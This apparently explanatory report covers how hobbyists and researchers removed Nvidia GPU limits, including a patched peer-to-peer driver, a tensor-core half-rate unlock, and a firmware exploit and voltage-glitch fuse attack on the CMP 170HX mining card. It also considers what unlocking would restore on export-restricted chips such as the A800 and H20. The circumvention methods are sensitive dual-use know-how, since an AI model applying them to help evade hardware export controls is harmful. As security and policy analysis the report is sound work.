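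Nvidia publishes part of its Linux driver as open source, and its installation notes include instructions for advanced users to build that part themselves. In April 2024 the start-up Tiny Corp released a modified copy, tinygrad's *open-gpu-kernel-modules*, that restored direct transfer between RTX 4090 cards. The project's example showed a speed of more than 50 gigabytes per second. One user got about 40, and another got memory errors with RTX 3090s. Volunteers later extended the work to other cards.

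Even 50 gigabytes per second is only about a twelfth of what NVLink carries on an A100. The modified driver made better use of the connection to the host computer, but it couldn't add NVLink to cards that lack it. The practical gain can also be small. *Dual RTX 5090 TP=2*, a post on a forum for software that runs language models, compared two RTX 5090s with direct transfer on and off and found a mean improvement of 2.7%. This result came from a single run, so the true effect could be zero. Two cards exchange less data than eight would, and training usually involves heavier traffic than answering a few users.

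Both locks were probably good enough for Nvidia's commercial purposes. A company that buys professional cards wants support and a driver that Nvidia stands behind, and may not want to depend on a volunteer's edited version to save money. But this reasoning doesn't apply to a buyer who can't legally get the better chip. When US export rules still counted link speed, a chip that stayed below the threshold only because of its driver would have formally complied, but its owner could have restored the link speed by installing different software.

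### The half-speed limit on gaming cards

In October 2026, hobbyists removed a limit that affects AI much more directly. A tensor core multiplies pairs of 16-bit numbers and adds up the products, keeping the running total in either 16 or 32 bits. TechSpot's *Modders unlock hidden AI power* (2026) explains that the 32-bit mode runs at half the speed of the 16-bit mode on GeForce cards. The RTX A6000, a workstation card that uses the same chip as some gaming cards, runs the 32-bit mode at full speed.

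Developers mostly train models in the 32-bit mode because a 16-bit total loses small contributions. The usual 16-bit format has 11 significant binary digits, so between 2,048 and 4,096 it can represent only even numbers. If a chip adds up 4,096 ones in this format, the total reaches 2,048 and stays there, because 2,049 rounds back down. A 32-bit total would stay exact up to about 16.8 million. Training consists largely of adding up many small corrections, so these errors can ruin it.

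Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia RTX 20, 30, and 40-series GPUs hacked* notes that Nvidia lists the half rate in its published specifications, and that the limit doesn't apply to the professional cards of the RTX 20 and RTX 30 generations. Nvidia presumably wanted to keep companies from buying gaming cards for AI work instead of much more expensive professional ones.

The first tool covered the RTX 30 cards, and other developers soon adapted it for the RTX 20 and RTX 40 series. It changes a speed setting on the chip before Nvidia's driver loads, and the ordinary driver then takes over. *Modders Unlock GeForce RTX 20, 30 And 40 GPUs* (Harper, 2026) collected results for several cards, and *Jelentős AI-gyorsítás Nvidia kártyákon moddal* (HardverFokusz.hu, 2026) added the RTX 2070. Speeds in the table are in trillions of operations per second.

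| Card | What the test measured | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 4090 | Raw instruction rate | 165.6 | 331.6 | 100% |
| RTX 3090 Ti | Matrix multiplication | 87.5 | 157.4 | 80% |
| RTX 3090 | Matrix multiplication in PyTorch, a common AI framework | 73.0 | 122.8 | 68% |
| RTX 2080 Ti | 16-bit products summed in 32 bits | 59.9 | 111 | 85% |
| RTX 2070 | Speed on AI work | 36 | 63 | 75% |

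The RTX 4090 figure is the most impressive but the least useful, because it measures how fast the chip can issue instructions when it is doing nothing else. An independent owner who tested real matrix multiplication on an RTX 4090 measured a gain of only 12 to 34%. The RTX 2080 Ti also gained less in its developer's matrix tests, 36 to 64% depending on matrix size.

Memory bandwidth can explain only some of this shortfall. The RTX 4090 reads about 1 trillion bytes per second from its memory, so the unlock moves the meeting point of the two ceilings in the roofline model from about 166 to 332 operations per byte. A job below 166 gains nothing, and a job above 332 could in theory run twice as fast. Multiplying two square 16-bit matrices with n rows takes 2n³ operations, and the chip must move at least 6n² bytes to read both and write the result:

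operations per byte = 2n³ ÷ 6n² = n/3

A large multiplication with 4,096 rows does about 1,365 operations per byte, far above the new point where the compute and memory limits meet, so it has enough arithmetic to benefit fully. Power is a more likely obstacle, because tensor cores draw a lot of it and a card lowers its clock when it reaches its power cap. The chip also may not move data from its internal storage to the tensor cores quickly enough.

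The roofline model correctly predicts that raising the peak does not speed up text generation. Writing an answer for one user takes about one operation per byte, which uses only 0.6% of the RTX 4090's peak even when locked. TechSpot reports that chatbots' writing speed hardly changed. Processing the user's prompt became 14 to 36% faster.

Image generation also gained. On an RTX 3080, HardverFokusz.hu reports an improvement of 28.8% with a popular image model. If the unlock exactly doubled the speed of the limited instructions and changed nothing else, one can estimate what share f of the original running time they took up:

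1 ÷ (1 − f/2) = 1.288, so f ≈ 0.45

In this simple example, more than half the time went to work that the limit had never slowed. So a buyer who sees "twice as fast" on a benchmark should expect a much smaller speedup on a complete job.

The unlock leaves the card's firmware unchanged, so the owner has to apply it again after switching the computer off. One version runs before the operating system starts and requires the owner to turn off Secure Boot, the computer's signature check on start-up software. Reapplying the unlock is a small nuisance at home. A data centre could automate it, but it would then depend on unofficial software every time a machine restarted.

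Reports differ on what kind of limit this was. Tom's Hardware calls the unlock a firmware exploit, while a post quoted by Harper describes the limits as "software-level". The owner doesn't replace the firmware or defeat its signature, so what probably matters is that the host computer could still change the speed setting. Signing protects the code that runs during start-up, but not a setting that the chip lets other software overwrite afterwards.

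The limit had nevertheless been in place for about eight years on the oldest of these cards, which went on sale in 2018. That is much longer than the mining limiter lasted, but it may be weak evidence of the lock's strength. Miners could calculate their losses in dollars per day as soon as the RTX 3060 launched, whereas few people ran large models at home before 2023. The later interest in cheap AI hardware gave hobbyists more reason to look for a way around the limit.

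It is also unclear whether the cards will survive constant use at the higher speed. The developer of the first tool considers damage very unlikely because the card's usual power management stays in place. The developer of the RTX 20 version warns that running the tensor cores at full speed may damage the hardware. Neither has published long-term results from a large number of cards.

Although the unlock improves benchmark results, it does not raise the RTX 4090's TPP under export rules, because the formula counts the fastest mode and Nvidia had left the 16-bit mode at full speed.

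### The mining card on the A100's die

The CMP 170HX resembles an export chip more than any gaming card does, because Nvidia took a data-centre die and restricted almost everything that would make it useful for AI. In 2023 niconiconi measured an unmodified card in detail and found it fast at the integer arithmetic that mining needs, but very slow at fused multiply-add, an instruction that multiplies two numbers and adds a third in one step. Most scientific and AI software uses this instruction heavily.

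Some owners found that they could avoid the slow instruction. When niconiconi ran a fluid simulation that used fused multiply-adds, the card processed 2,276 million grid cells per second. Changing two lines of code so that the program multiplied and added in separate steps raised this to 7,681 million, which is 90% of the 8,526 million that a real A100 reached. The card came this close despite its severe arithmetic limit because the simulation depends mostly on memory bandwidth, which Nvidia had left almost intact.

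This trick had limited value for AI. *Exploration of Cryptocurrency Mining-Specific GPUs in AI Applications* (2025) found that the trick restored ordinary 32-bit arithmetic to only about 6 trillion operations per second, roughly half of what the unlocked card later delivered. The paper also found that 16-bit arithmetic outside the tensor cores seemed unrestricted, at about 50 trillion operations per second in theory, but that frameworks such as PyTorch did not use it. No change to a program could give the card more than its 8 or 10 gigabytes of memory.

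In August 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia crypto mining GPUs hacked to restore locked-away VRAM* reported that a software tool had raised the memory of the card's 8-gigabyte version to 64 gigabytes and that of the 10-gigabyte version to 40. The cards were selling for about $250 at the time. Few people had expected a full unlock. niconiconi had thought that firmware signing made it unlikely, and wasn't sure whether the restriction on the card's link to the host came from fuses, other hardware or the BIOS.

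Krohn (2026), in *FACEB13D exploit*, a talk at a hacker conference in Darmstadt that September, put the unlocked card's speed at about 200 trillion operations per second. This is what one would expect if all 70 of its SMs ran at the A100's full rate:

70 × 2,048 × 1.41 billion ≈ 202 trillion

The software unlock therefore seems to have removed the limit on 16-bit tensor arithmetic completely, without switching on any more SMs.

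Before attempting this, the researchers had to find out whether firmware or fuses imposed the limits. If Nvidia had burned them into the die, there would have been little point in attacking the firmware. Krohn's group loaded several versions of the mining card's BIOS onto an A100 engineering sample, an early card made for testing, and tested how it behaved. They concluded that the BIOS firmware, not fuses or permanent defects, imposed the limits on arithmetic and memory.

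The A100 sample card's fuses stayed the same throughout the test, so a limit that appeared and disappeared with the BIOS must have come from the BIOS. However, the test cannot rule out further limits in a mining card's own fuses. Unlocking actual mining cards supplied most of the missing evidence, since it restored 56 gigabytes of memory and the full tensor rate without changing the fuses.

The software unlock did not restore everything. In 2023 niconiconi found that the mining card's memory connection was 4,096 bits wide, which corresponds to four stacks of HBM at the standard 1,024 bits each. At 16 gigabytes per stack, that makes 64 gigabytes, the amount the software unlock delivered. *Using voltage glitching to unleash the A100 in my mining card* (Kate, 2026) reports reaching up to 80 gigabytes and between about 120 and 126 SMs with a hardware attack on the fuse settings, so fuses apparently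 disabled a fifth stack and many of the SMs. "Firmware, not fuses" therefore correctly describes the limits on most of the missing memory and on the tensor cores' speed, but not those on the whole card.

Part of the limit on the host link was in the circuit board rather than the driver or firmware. Nvidia had left off some components, which cut the number of working lanes from sixteen to four. niconiconi pointed out that an owner could solder the missing components on.

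A flaw in correctly signed firmware made the software unlock possible. After the chip started a genuine Nvidia program, the researchers exploited a mistake in it to run their own instructions with that program's privileges. They bypassed the limits without Nvidia's production signing key, even though the signature check worked as intended.

Stricter control of driver releases and better detection would have helped Nvidia protect the mining limiter. On the CMP 170HX, the limit applied to every program and Nvidia hadn't accidentally released a version without it, but one programming mistake was enough to defeat it. To prevent this, Nvidia would have had to write all its top-level firmware without such a mistake, and it is hard to be confident that any large body of code has none.

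The card's limits went unbroken for about five years, but as with the gaming cards, for part of that time few people had a reason to try. At launch the card cost about $5,000, according to niconiconi, and its owners used it for mining, which the limits did not slow. After Ethereum stopped using mining in 2022, the price fell to between $400 and $500 by late 2023. By 2026 a memory shortage had made the hidden gigabytes valuable. A Chinese company with thousands of H20s would have had a strong reason to look for such a flaw from the day the chips arrived.

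### What Nvidia can do after the sale

Nvidia could respond to the GeForce unlock with a new driver that checks the speed setting and changes it back. Owners who wanted the extra speed could stay on the current driver, as miners did when new drivers made the mining limiter stricter. On Linux, they could also edit the open-source part of the driver, if Nvidia had put the check there.

Avoiding new drivers causes more problems over time, because old drivers lack fixes for bugs and security holes, and new AI software eventually stops supporting them. Owners can't freely combine parts from different releases, since NVIDIA says in its notes that anyone who builds the open part from source must use the same version as the rest of the package. A hobbyist may be unable to run new AI software after a few years, but a large company could pay engineers to keep an old driver working with it, or to remove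 the unwanted check from each new release.

Fixing a flaw in signed firmware requires new firmware. The driver loads some firmware onto the chip at every start, and some is stored in the card's own memory, where the owner has to install an update. In both cases the owner can keep using the flawed version. It still has a valid Nvidia signature, so the chip will accept it unless something makes the chip reject that version.

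Revocation lets a chip maker withdraw its approval of code it has already signed. The Linux kernel documentation shows that Nvidia's start-up firmware can carry several signatures, each labelled with a version. These labels presumably help the chip reject firmware older than a set minimum version. The minimum is effective against an owner only if it is stored where the owner can't lower it, such as in fuses that the chip can burn but not restore.

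When Nvidia finds a flaw and raises the minimum firmware version, the change reaches a chip only when the host computer runs Nvidia's update, and the chip's owner controls that computer. Companies with no interest in unlocking their chips will install the update along with all the others, but the owners it is meant to stop are the most likely to refuse it. Refusal would carry an immediate penalty only if the chip needed regular permission from its maker to keep running at full speed.

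The boot ROM is the hardest part to repair, because Nvidia cannot rewrite it even with the owner's help. If the flaw were there, it would be permanent in every chip with that die design, unless later firmware could stop attackers from reaching it.

Nvidia can do much more for chips still in the factory, because it can install corrected firmware and raise the minimum version before selling them. Similarly, it shipped revised RTX 3060s with a BIOS that blocked the leaked driver. This only helps while Nvidia is still making the product. The CMP 170HX had been on the market for five years when its unlock appeared, and buyers were getting the cards second-hand.

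## Limits set by fuses and switched-off units

The software unlock of 2026 restored most of the CMP 170HX's memory and the full 16-bit speed of its tensor cores, but it left 58 of the die's 128 SMs switched off. Fuses enforced that limit and several others. In November 2026, Kate published a hardware attack that changes the fuse settings on a die that Nvidia has used in almost 20 products.

### How a fuse works

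A fuse on a chip is a strip of metal or silicon so thin that a strong current can blow it, pushing atoms along the strip until its resistance rises sharply. Some chips use antifuses, which start out disconnected and connect when the maker applies a high voltage. Each fuse or antifuse stores one bit, which can change only once. Antipov (2026), in *Один провал напряжения против заводской защиты NVIDIA*, counts 16,384 fuses on the GA100, or two kilobytes of data.

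A blown fuse doesn't cut the power to an SM directly. At power-on, a small controller measures the fuses and copies their values into registers, and the rest of the chip takes its settings from these copies:

blown or intact fuse → measurement at power-on → copy in a register → unit off or on

The fuse is the strongest part of this chain, because repairing it would mean rebuilding a microscopic strip inside a finished chip. The later steps are weaker because a disturbance during the measurement can produce a wrong value, and software with enough privileges may be able to overwrite a register. King of Computer Media's *Best-value modded AI card appears!* (2026) describes the software unlock as overriding some of the copied values, which would explain how the unlock restored so much without changing any fuses.

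Engineers had good reason to treat fusing as permanent. The oldest fuses, made of nickel and chromium, sometimes grew back after they were blown, but makers replaced them with silicon ones. Nobody can restore a blown fuse, but a chip can still blow its intact fuses years after it is sold. IBM introduced its electronic fuses in 2004 so that a chip could adjust itself in use, for example by blowing a fuse when one of its parts began to fail. A maker who wants the settings to be final therefore has to block further changes.

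On Nvidia's chips, this block is itself a fuse setting, as Popular AI explained in *NVIDIA CMP 170HX* (2026). The controller reads it with the other fuse settings at power-on, and a disturbance at that moment can make the chip fail to detect it.

### Broken units and units switched off by choice

A disabled unit may be broken or sound, and the fuse gives no clue as to which. Only a sound one can come back, so the most that an unlock can achieve is

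restorable units = units on + units off − broken units

In 2009, AMD was selling two- and three-core processors made from four-core dies. That February, a Korean enthusiast found how to switch on the disabled core of a Phenom II X3, as TechPowerUp's *Phenom II X3 Can be Unlocked to Phenom II X4?* (2009) reported. The owner only had to change an overclocking option that certain motherboards offered. Tom's Hardware's *Phenom II* calculated that this turned a $135 processor into a $190 one.

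TechPowerUp wrote that unlocking worked only if the disabled core was healthy enough to run, and that the production batch mattered. Fudzilla's *Phenom II X3 to X4 hack works* called it a lottery because AMD had apparently cut some good four-core dies down to three cores, but other processors became unstable with all four running. In the Tom's Hardware test, partly reproduced in 3DTested's *Phenom II*, the testers unlocked all three samples of a model with part of its cache disabled. Two three-core processors never showed any sign of a fourth core, whatever the testers tried.

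One of the test's processors had a fourth core that was neither dead nor fully sound. The core soon failed a stress test, but after some adjustment it ran for an hour without an error. That may satisfy someone who plays games, but it is weak evidence that the core could run for months in a data centre.

AnandTech found that unlocking the two-core Phenom II X2 555 also depended on luck. The reviewer thought most buyers would do better with an Intel processor at that price, except those who managed to switch on the other two cores. AMD also launched the Radeon HD 6950 graphics card in December 2010 with 1,408 of the die's 1,536 arithmetic units switched on, and many owners enabled the rest by loading the BIOS of the more expensive HD 6970.

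AMD's buyers could gain one or two cores by unlocking them, and any of those cores might be defective. Unlocking is much more likely to yield working units when the maker has switched off far more units than are likely to be defective, as on the CMP 170HX, which had 58 SMs switched off.

### How Intel closed off AVX-512

Intel's Alder Lake processors, launched in November 2021, show what a maker can do once customers have found a disabled unit. They combine large, fast cores with small, efficient ones. Only the large cores contain circuits for AVX-512, a set of instructions that process 512 bits at a time, or sixteen 32-bit numbers. Intel had said that it would fuse the feature off in all Alder Lake processors.

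Cutress and Frumusanu (2021), in *The Intel 12th Gen Core i9-12900K Review*, reported at launch that the AVX-512 unit was still in the silicon. Motherboard makers soon let owners turn it on, provided they turned off the small cores, according to PC Gamer's *Intel kills Alder Lake AVX-512 support for good*.

Intel responded with new microcode, firmware that the processor loads when it starts. The microcode blocked AVX-512 only on computers that received it. Klotz noted in *Intel Reportedly Kills AVX-512 on Alder Lake CPUs* that owners could keep their existing BIOS, although most boards would eventually ship with the new microcode. Other owners found ways around the block.

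In March 2022 Intel began using fuses to disable AVX-512 on Alder Lake processors. Intel's *Is AVX-512 Fused Off on Alder Lake Client Products?* acknowledges that certain early desktop processors shipped without the fuse setting and says that later ones will have it. TechPowerUp's *Intel is Now Fusing Off AVX-512 support in Alder Lake CPUs* (2022) says the early processors might be collector's items.

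Intel took about four months to move the limit from firmware to fuses, but only for processors it had not yet sold. For an export chip, the number of units already delivered when someone finds the weakness would matter more than how quickly the maker fixes the next batch.

### What the software unlock had left locked

Outsiders often guessed wrong about which of the CMP 170HX's limits were set by fuses. In 2024 Hackaday wrote that Nvidia had used fuses to slow the card's multiply-add instructions, but in 2026 software restored those instructions to full speed.

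The software unlock did not turn on NVLink or the disabled SMs, or speed up the slow 8-bit arithmetic. King of Computer Media reports that the researchers could not raise the link to the host computer beyond second-generation PCIe, two generations behind the A100, and suspected that a fuse was responsible. They also failed to turn on the memory's built-in error correction. Jon Pry, the Arizona State University researcher whose paper described the software flaw, said that no method had been found to remove the remaining limits, but did not claim they were proven unbreakable.

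That caution was justified. In September 2026 Krohn still described 64 gigabytes as all of the card's usable memory. By November, Kate had shown that most of the cards she examined had 80. An estimate of the card's restorable performance based on the best attack known in September would have missed a fifth of the memory and more than 40% of the working SMs.

### The hardware unlock of November 2026

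Kate's attack briefly lowers the chip's supply voltage. A digital circuit needs enough voltage for its signals to settle before the next clock tick, and if the voltage falls too low, the circuit may store a wrong value. Kate looked for a drop severe enough to make the fuse controller misread its protection settings but mild enough that the chip still started and ran.

Once that happened, the controller accepted new fuse values. Kate then blew the fuses, making a permanent change that remained after the temporary voltage drop ended. From then on, the card starts up unlocked, unlike the unlocked GeForce cards.

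No driver or firmware update can restore the old fuse values. Nvidia could still write a driver that blocks such a card. In Kate's system, the card has the CMP 170HX's identification number but reports 80 gigabytes, a combination Nvidia never sold. Owners could avoid that driver, as they can any other.

The table compares the 8-gigabyte version of the card before and after each unlock. Arithmetic speeds are in trillions of operations per second, for 16-bit numbers outside the tensor cores.

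| | As sold | After the software unlock | After the hardware unlock | Retail A100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usable memory | 8 GB | 64 GB | 80 GB on nine of ten cards, 64 GB on the other | 40 or 80 GB |
| SMs switched on | 70 | 70 | About 120–126 | 108 |
| 16-bit arithmetic | About 50 in theory | 50.1 | 85.9 | 72.5 |
| NVLink | No | No | Yes, between two cards | Yes |

Kate checked the memory by writing data across all of it and reading it back, and by running language models with two widely used serving programs. These tests are fairly good evidence that the memory works, but weaker evidence that it will keep working, since data-centre chips have to run for years and neither test lasted nearly that long.

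If Kate's ten cards were a random sample, a standard 95% confidence interval for the share of all such cards with 80 working gigabytes would run from about 55% to nearly 100%. The sample may not have been random, since second-hand cards from one seller often come from the same production batch.

The SM counts are more informative, because each card provides many units to test. Nvidia had switched off 58 SMs on every card, and between 50 and 56 of them worked:

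70 + 58 − (2 to 8 broken) = 120 to 126

When the card appeared, Brosdahl assumed in *NVIDIA CMP 170HX Mining Card Tested* that Nvidia was using it to get rid of broken GA100s. But the dies in Kate's range have at least twelve more working SMs than an A100 needs, so broken SMs can't have kept them out of that product. Nvidia may have rejected some of them for another fault, such as excessive power draw or a bad memory stack. It may also have had more good dies than orders for A100s, when miners were paying thousands of dollars per card.

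### Links between cards

Kate connected two unlocked cards, and the driver's listing shows twelve NVLink connections between them, the full number on an A100. The listing shows the connections are active but doesn't measure how much data they carry.

Antipov reports that, besides overcoming the fuses, enabling NVLink required further work on the circuit board and a way around a firmware check. A maker can put several locks on the same feature, so that an owner has to defeat all of them. Here the extra locks made the job harder but did not prevent it. The result also involved only two cards, whereas a typical A100 server has eight and a large training cluster has thousands.

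Antipov reports that Kate also restored the link to the host computer to the fourth-generation PCIe speed that the A100 uses. In her published benchmark run, however, the link ran at the third-generation rate and carried about 13 gigabytes per second, compared with about 1 on the card as sold.

Kate believes the same method can unlock the card's video and image decoders, and a feature that splits one GPU into isolated parts for different users, but she hasn't tested any of them. The splitting feature would interest a company that rents out chips. Training a large model requires none of the three.

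### One to 48 hours per card

Finding a disturbance that works takes one to 48 hours, and the right conditions differ from chip to chip. The equipment is cheap. Kate's circuit board costs about $8 to $10, according to Leong (2026) in *An $8 Hack Unleashes 80GB On NVIDIA's 8GB Mining GPU*.

Others repeated the work. According to Popular AI, a hobbyist reported on 15 November, five days after Kate's article appeared, reaching 80 gigabytes and 126 SMs after nearly 15 hours, with help from AI coding tools. Another developer adapted the attack to an inexpensive hobby board. These reports matter more than an eleventh card from Kate would, because they show that the result doesn't depend on one person's skill or equipment.

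Owners have also reported failures, some of them while changing the fuses. That is the most dangerous step, because the change is permanent and a wrong value can leave the card useless. An owner who makes a mistake with the software unlock can usually go back to the original driver. The failure rate is hard to estimate from forum posts, because people tend to publicise their successes more than their ruined cards.

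### Is the unlocked card faster than an A100?

Many headlines said so, because the unlocked card beat a retail A100 by 18% in one test. Amir (2026), in *Voltage glitch unlocks 80GB on Nvidia's CMP 170HX*, objected that the claim rests on a single benchmark. The result itself is plausible. The test measures 16-bit multiply-adds outside the tensor cores, of which each SM can do 256 per clock cycle, or 512 operations. The theoretical maximum is therefore

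SMs × 512 × 1.41 billion cycles per second

| Card | SMs | Theoretical maximum | Measured | Share reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMP 170HX after the software unlock | 70 | 50.5 | 50.1 | 99% |
| Retail A100 | 108 | 78.0 | 72.5 | 93% |
| CMP 170HX after the hardware unlock | 124 | 89.5 | 85.9 | 96% |

The unlocked card in this test had 124 SMs, 15% more than an A100, which accounts for most of the 18% gap. The rest arose because the retail A100 fell further short of its own maximum than the unlocked card did, perhaps due to a lower power cap or warmer surroundings. With another A100, the gap might have been a few points smaller or larger.

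The test is a poor guide to AI work, though, because AI software does most of its arithmetic on the tensor cores, which are about four times as fast. If all 124 SMs ran their tensor cores at the A100's rate, the card would reach

124 × 2,048 × 1.41 billion ≈ 358 trillion operations per second

compared with 312 trillion for the A100. Real programs would get less. In *Cheaper way to go 1T vram(170hx + 4 sparks)*, cards with only the software unlock reached 163 trillion in 16-bit matrix multiplication, about 80% of their theoretical 202.

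It is less clear whether the hardware unlock removed the limit on 8-bit arithmetic. The software unlock had left the tensor cores at only 44 trillion 8-bit operations per second. Kate's benchmark recorded 81 trillion, but it used ordinary 8-bit instructions, which don't run on the tensor cores, so it doesn't show whether they are still limited. If they are, the card would be far slower than an A100 for the many models that people run in 8-bit form.

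When a model answers a single user, memory bandwidth matters more than the extra SMs. Kate measured a read speed of 1,883 gigabytes per second, and Nvidia rates the 80-gigabyte A100 at 1,935, so the two should generate text at about the same speed. The gain over the software unlock is larger because the hardware unlock adds a fifth memory stack. The forum user measured 1,600 gigabytes per second with four.

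The best of these cards roughly match an A100 in the ways people have tested. For export policy, the comparison with the card as sold matters more. Nvidia sold the card with a tenth of its memory and little more than half of its working SMs enabled, and an owner with patience and cheap equipment recovered nearly all of the working hardware.

### Why a blown fuse should only restrict

The voltage attack let Kate blow fuses that Nvidia had meant to protect. On the GA100, blowing additional fuses can give the owner more access. Kate argues that blowing a fuse should always make a chip more restricted, since nobody can reverse it at a reasonable cost. On a chip designed that way, blowing the fuses would have gained her nothing permanent.

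One can put the rule more exactly. Let F be the set of fuses that the maker has blown at the time of sale, and F′ the set at some later date. Because a blown fuse stays blown, F′ always contains F. If P(F) is what the chip can do with that set, a sound design guarantees that

whenever F′ contains F, P(F′) ≤ P(F)

Suppose a chip has one fuse per SM, and blowing it switches that SM off. An attacker who can blow any fuse on this chip can only switch off more SMs. Now suppose the chip also lets the maker add records that override earlier settings. The old fuse stays blown, but an attacker who can write records can turn the SM back on. Popular AI describes the unlock this way, as adding permanent records that re-enable working hardware.

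Nvidia hasn't explained why it designed the GA100 this way. A plausible reason is that a maker that can relax a setting can correct factory mistakes and respond to changes in orders. A test might wrongly mark a good SM as broken, or orders might change after the factory has assigned a die to a cheap product. Relaxing the setting would save a die worth thousands of dollars. Under Kate's rule, the maker would have to sell that die as the lesser product or throw it away.

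Voltage attacks could still work on a chip that follows the rule. On the chip with one fuse per SM, a well-timed disturbance could make the controller read a blown fuse as intact, and the SM would then work until the power next went off. But the owner would have to repeat the attack at every start, with the equipment permanently attached to each card. A hobbyist with one card might tolerate this. If the attack took as long as Kate's, a data centre would face up to 48 hours of attempts per chip after every power cut. The rule therefore protects best against data centres, which have the most to gain from unlocking.

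### What no unlock can bring back

On each of Kate's cards, two to eight of the die's 128 SMs are broken, and the tenth card's missing 16 gigabytes of memory apparently don't work either. Changing the fuses can turn a broken unit on but can't make its results correct.

Unlocking a chip also cannot supply parts that are missing. Nvidia sold a 10-gigabyte version of the CMP 170HX, but Kate puts the memory in its package at only about 40 gigabytes, half as much as in the 8-gigabyte version. Popular AI describes an experimental configuration that made the 10-gigabyte card report 80 gigabytes, but programs froze or produced errors when using more than about 40. The amount of memory a chip reports is therefore poor evidence of how much it can use, and an inspector would have to fill the memory and read it back to find out how much works.

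An unlock also cannot add functions that the designers never put on the die. Nvidia's next data-centre generation, Hopper, has circuits that multiply 8-bit floating-point numbers, a format that has become common in AI. The GA100 has no such circuits, so even a card with every SM working would lack this function.

### Other dies with the same kind of weakness

The flaw that Kate used is in the GA100 die, which the A800 also uses. Voltage attacks in general are much more common. GCVE's *CWE 1247*, a catalogue of chips with poor protection against voltage and clock disturbances, includes a 2024 case in which a voltage drop during start-up bypassed the security bit on some Microchip microcontrollers. In 2021 researchers used cheap equipment to break into the start-up code of one of Nvidia's embedded processors. Nvidia repeated their experiments and confirmed the problem, but the GA100 had been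 on sale for a year by then.

A maker can design later chips with such attacks in mind. Raspberry Pi did this after publicly challenging hackers to break into its RP2350 microcontroller. They succeeded using voltage drops, electromagnetic pulses and lasers, and the company strengthened the start-up code in a later revision. *Shoot on (Core)Sight* (2026) describes an attack on that revision. The researchers had used permanent settings to disable the debugging port, which gives deep access to a processor, and had set the chip's disturbance detectors to their highest sensitivity. They studied the chip with a microscope that picks up the faint light from switching transistors, then re-enabled the port with a laser.

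The hardening seems to have raised the price of an attack from a few dollars to the cost of a laboratory, but it didn't make the permanent setting safe. It also limited what the attackers could gain, because signed firmware had already locked the chip's secret data during start-up and the restored port couldn't by itself reveal it. The experiment covered a single chip, and using a laser on thousands of processors would be harder. Neither the equipment nor the number of chips would be much of an obstacle for a state laboratory that only needs to understand a design once.

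Kate told Nvidia's product security team about the GA100 flaw before publishing. She reports that another researcher had found it independently, which makes it more likely that others have found it without telling anyone. As far as is publicly known, Nvidia has not responded or said whether its later dies have the same flaw, and nobody has demonstrated it on one.

This lack of results is only weak evidence that the later dies are safe, because failed attempts to unlock them are expensive. A hobbyist could afford to ruin a few mining cards at $250 each, but the Chinese orders for H20s work out at about $12,000 per chip.

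## The chips made for China and what unlocking them would return

Nvidia has cut down its chips for China in two ways because the US rules changed. The 2022 rules covered chips that combined fast arithmetic with fast links, so Nvidia slowed the links of the A800 and H800 and left their AI arithmetic alone. The October 2023 rules dropped link speed as a criterion, so Nvidia designed the H20 with slow arithmetic and fast links. Unlocking an A800 would therefore restore link speed, while unlocking an H20 would restore arithmetic speed.

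The last column of the table gives total processing performance (TPP), worked out from Nvidia's quoted peak speeds.

| Chip | Original | What Nvidia reduced | What it left alone | TPP, original → reduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A800 | A100 | NVLink, from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second | Arithmetic, memory | 4,992 → 4,992 |
| H800 | H100 | NVLink, from 900 to 400 gigabytes per second; 64-bit arithmetic | AI arithmetic, memory | 15,800 → 15,800 |
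| H20 | H100 | 16-bit tensor arithmetic, from 989 to 148 trillion operations per second | NVLink (the memory is larger and faster than the H100's) | 15,800 → 2,370 |
| RTX 4090 D | RTX 4090 | SMs, from 128 to 114 | Memory | 5,300 → 4,700 |
| RTX 5090 D | RTX 5090 | Tensor arithmetic, by 29% | SMs, memory | 6,700 → 4,750 |

### Full arithmetic, slower links

The A800 is nearly identical to the A100. Lenovo Press' *ThinkSystem NVIDIA A800 PCIe 4.0 GPUs* (2023), a guide for people selling Lenovo servers, gives the speed of NVLink as the only difference between the two. It also lists 8,192 arithmetic cores for the A800, which would mean that all 128 SMs were enabled. That figure is probably an error, because the guide also lists a speed of 312 trillion operations per second, which is what 108 SMs deliver.

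Clarke's *Nvidia hobbles A100 chip to meet US export control rules* reports that the 2022 rule applied to chips with both a link speed of at least 600 gigabytes per second and an 8-bit speed of at least 600 trillion operations per second. The A100 met both conditions, with 600 and 624, so Nvidia could escape the rule by reducing either speed, and it reduced the link speed.

It did the same with the H800 in 2023. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a paper by engineers at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, reports that the H800 is also slower than the H100 at 64-bit arithmetic. Physical simulations need 64-bit numbers, but AI training hardly uses them.

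Nvidia probably limited the A800 and H800 to 400 gigabytes per second by switching off whole NVLink links instead of slowing all of them. Each link carries 50 gigabytes per second, so eight links give exactly 400. The A100 has twelve links and the H100 has eighteen, so this would mean switching off four on the A800 and ten on the H800.

Restoring the links would not make either chip calculate any faster. It would only shorten the time that chips in the same server spend waiting for each other's data. Moving a given amount of data would take a third less time on an A800 and five ninths less on an H800. If a job spends a share s of its running time waiting for NVLink, then on an H800

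speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − 5s/9)

A job that spends 20% of its time waiting for data from other chips would run 12.5% faster on a restored H800 and about 7% faster on a restored A800. A job that already transfers data while it calculates would gain almost nothing.

### Nvidia's assurance about the A800

When the A800 became public in November 2022, Nvidia told Reuters that the chip met the US government's test for reduced export control and "cannot be programmed to exceed it". Euronews (2022) carried the statement and reported that Nvidia declined to say whether it had consulted the Commerce Department about the chip.

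HotHardware immediately raised doubts about the A800 in *NVIDIA's A800 Data Center GPU Sidesteps US Ban On Chip Exports*, asking whether Chinese customers might "overclock" it back to the A100's level. It guessed that Nvidia had used a lock like the Lite Hash Rate mining limiter, and remarked that the company seemed confident that a nation state couldn't hack it. NiceHash had fully unlocked most cards with the mining limiter six months earlier.

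The comparison is a fair comment on Nvidia's record of assurances, but it is less useful for predicting whether the lock would hold, because disguising a program can't make a switched-off link carry data.

Nvidia gave a slightly different version in AI Business' *Nvidia Offers Slower AI Chip to China Amid US Export Ban*, where a spokesperson says the A800 hardware "ensures" that the chip always meets the test. Taken literally, this suggests fuses or missing wiring rather than a driver or BIOS setting. But this is a press statement, Nvidia has not published the chip's design, and a spokesperson might well describe signed firmware as part of the hardware.

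"Programmed" is also a narrow word. Nvidia could have said truthfully in 2021 that no program would switch on the CMP 170HX's disabled SMs, yet Kate's voltage attack switched them on. A government relying on such an assurance would want to know whether it covers owners who physically modify the hardware.

### From the mining card to the A800

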